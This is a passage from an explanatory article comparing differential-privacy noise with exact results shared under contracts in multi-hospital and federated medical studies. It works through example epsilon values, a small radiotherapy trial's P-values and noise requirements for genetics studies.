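Späth and colleagues recommend an ε of 0.75 for studies with more than 400 patients, 1 for more than 200 and 3 for smaller studies. A study the size of Munich–Rome would therefore use an ε of 3, which allows a result to be 20 times as likely with a given patient as without. Patients in small studies thus get the weakest guarantee, although they are the hardest to hide. Partea's Cox model, which estimates how factors such as age or treatment affect survival, has no option to add noise.

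### The case for noise

In *sPLINK*, Nasirigerdeh, Torkzadehmahani and colleagues (2022) call a method "privacy-aware" if the raw data stay with their holders, and "privacy-preserving" only if it also limits what the results can reveal about a person. By these definitions, secure aggregation is merely privacy-aware. Of the methods they discuss, only those with differential privacy are privacy-preserving.

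Two papers add noise for this reason. *Differentially private federated learning with Byzantine-robust aggregation* (2026) uses it to protect whole banks and hospitals. *Combining Homomorphic Encryption and Differential Privacy in Federated Learning for Model Inspection* (Yıldırım, Kaya and colleagues, 2026) shows that the noise can have a smaller downside if participants add it later.

Yıldırım and colleagues trained a handwriting-recognition model entirely under encryption and added noise only to the finished model. Its error on test data (the loss) was 1.09, compared with 2.37 when participants added noise in every round. Estimated privacy was also better, with an ε of 4.32 instead of 7.26. The ε values come from a simulated attack rather than a proof, so a stronger attack could give higher ones.

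The evidence that noise leaves results accurate comes from groups much larger than two or three hospitals. In the experiments by Yıldırım and colleagues, each participant stood for one individual, and Sedimo and colleagues simulated thousands of participants. These experiments don't show that noise works for a small consortium, although the argument that exact results can leak information still applies to one.

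### The case for exact results under contract

The result of a small study may depend on one or two patients. In the Munich–Rome study, tumours disappeared completely in 5 of the 10 patients who received a high radiation dose, but in only 5 of the 36 who received a lower one (P = 0.027). If the hospitals had added noise to just the first count, with ε = 1, and rounded the result, the count would have been wrong by at least one patient 61% of the time. With 4 of the 10 patients instead of 5, the same test gives P = 0.087, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

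Differential privacy is meant to obscure this kind of dependence on one patient. Its supporters could reasonably argue that a finding this fragile needs confirmation anyway, but rare-disease researchers often have no larger study to turn to, and noise would weaken the little evidence they have.

Genetics studies may need much more noise because they can release millions of figures. Nasirigerdeh and colleagues used exact secure sums to test about 5 million genetic variants in 3,699 people and got practically the same results as from pooled data. If they had released a noisy count for every variant with a total ε of 1, simply adding up the ε of each count would have required noise with a standard deviation of about 7 million per count. The tighter accounting that Sedimo and colleagues use, with δ set to one in a million, still gives about 12,000. Releasing counts for only a few variants would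 require far less noise.

Nasirigerdeh and colleagues accept the risk of releasing exact results. They acknowledge that the released sums could reveal patients' sex if a study had only slightly more patients than variables, and they consider reconstruction difficult but possible in larger studies.

If the noise is in the model itself, people can use the model as often as they like, because further processing cannot weaken the privacy guarantee. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Survival Support Vector Machines for Cross-Institutional Time-To-Event Analysis* (Späth, Sewald and colleagues, 2024) mistakenly argues that the guarantee covers only a limited number of uses, so giving the model to all participants would void it. That limit applies when a server adds fresh noise to each prediction from an exact model. The paper also objects that a meaningful amount of noise makes the model much less accurate,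 which is a sound objection for small datasets.

Contracts and access controls can replace some of this protection. Ballhausen and colleagues describe documents that named everyone with access to the system and defined what each could do. An external partner signed a seven-page undertaking on confidentiality and permitted uses, and the software licence listed one authorised person for each of the three parties. *Hospital Transfer Between Primary and Secondary Metabolic Bariatric Surgery in The Netherlands* used secure multiparty computation to follow patients from one hospital to another, with an authorisation key that only the researchers had.

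Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people working on federated learning between organisations for *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*. The interviews suggest that organisations already depend heavily on such agreements. They list contracts and a central coordinator as ways to establish trust, and cryptography as a way to work with parties who do not trust each other. One platform developer said the main obstacles were "often organizational or contractual rather than technical". The interviews show what practitioners find difficult, but not whether contracts prevent leaks.

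A contract can forbid a hospital from working out its partner's figures or trying to identify patients, and it can set penalties, but the hospital could still subtract its own figures from the total. The contract also does not bind people who read the published results. Output checks, such as quotas and minimum counts, have to protect patients from those readers, but they set no general limit on what someone with additional knowledge can infer.

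The better approach therefore depends on whom the hospitals want to protect, and from whom. Two hospitals cannot use noise to hide their totals from each other and still get a useful count. If they trust each other with the totals, they can work with exact figures under a contract and add noise only to what they publish. At ε = 1, this noise would protect a patient well in a single large count, but a table with dozens of small counts would need either a much weaker guarantee or so much noise that it would be of little use.
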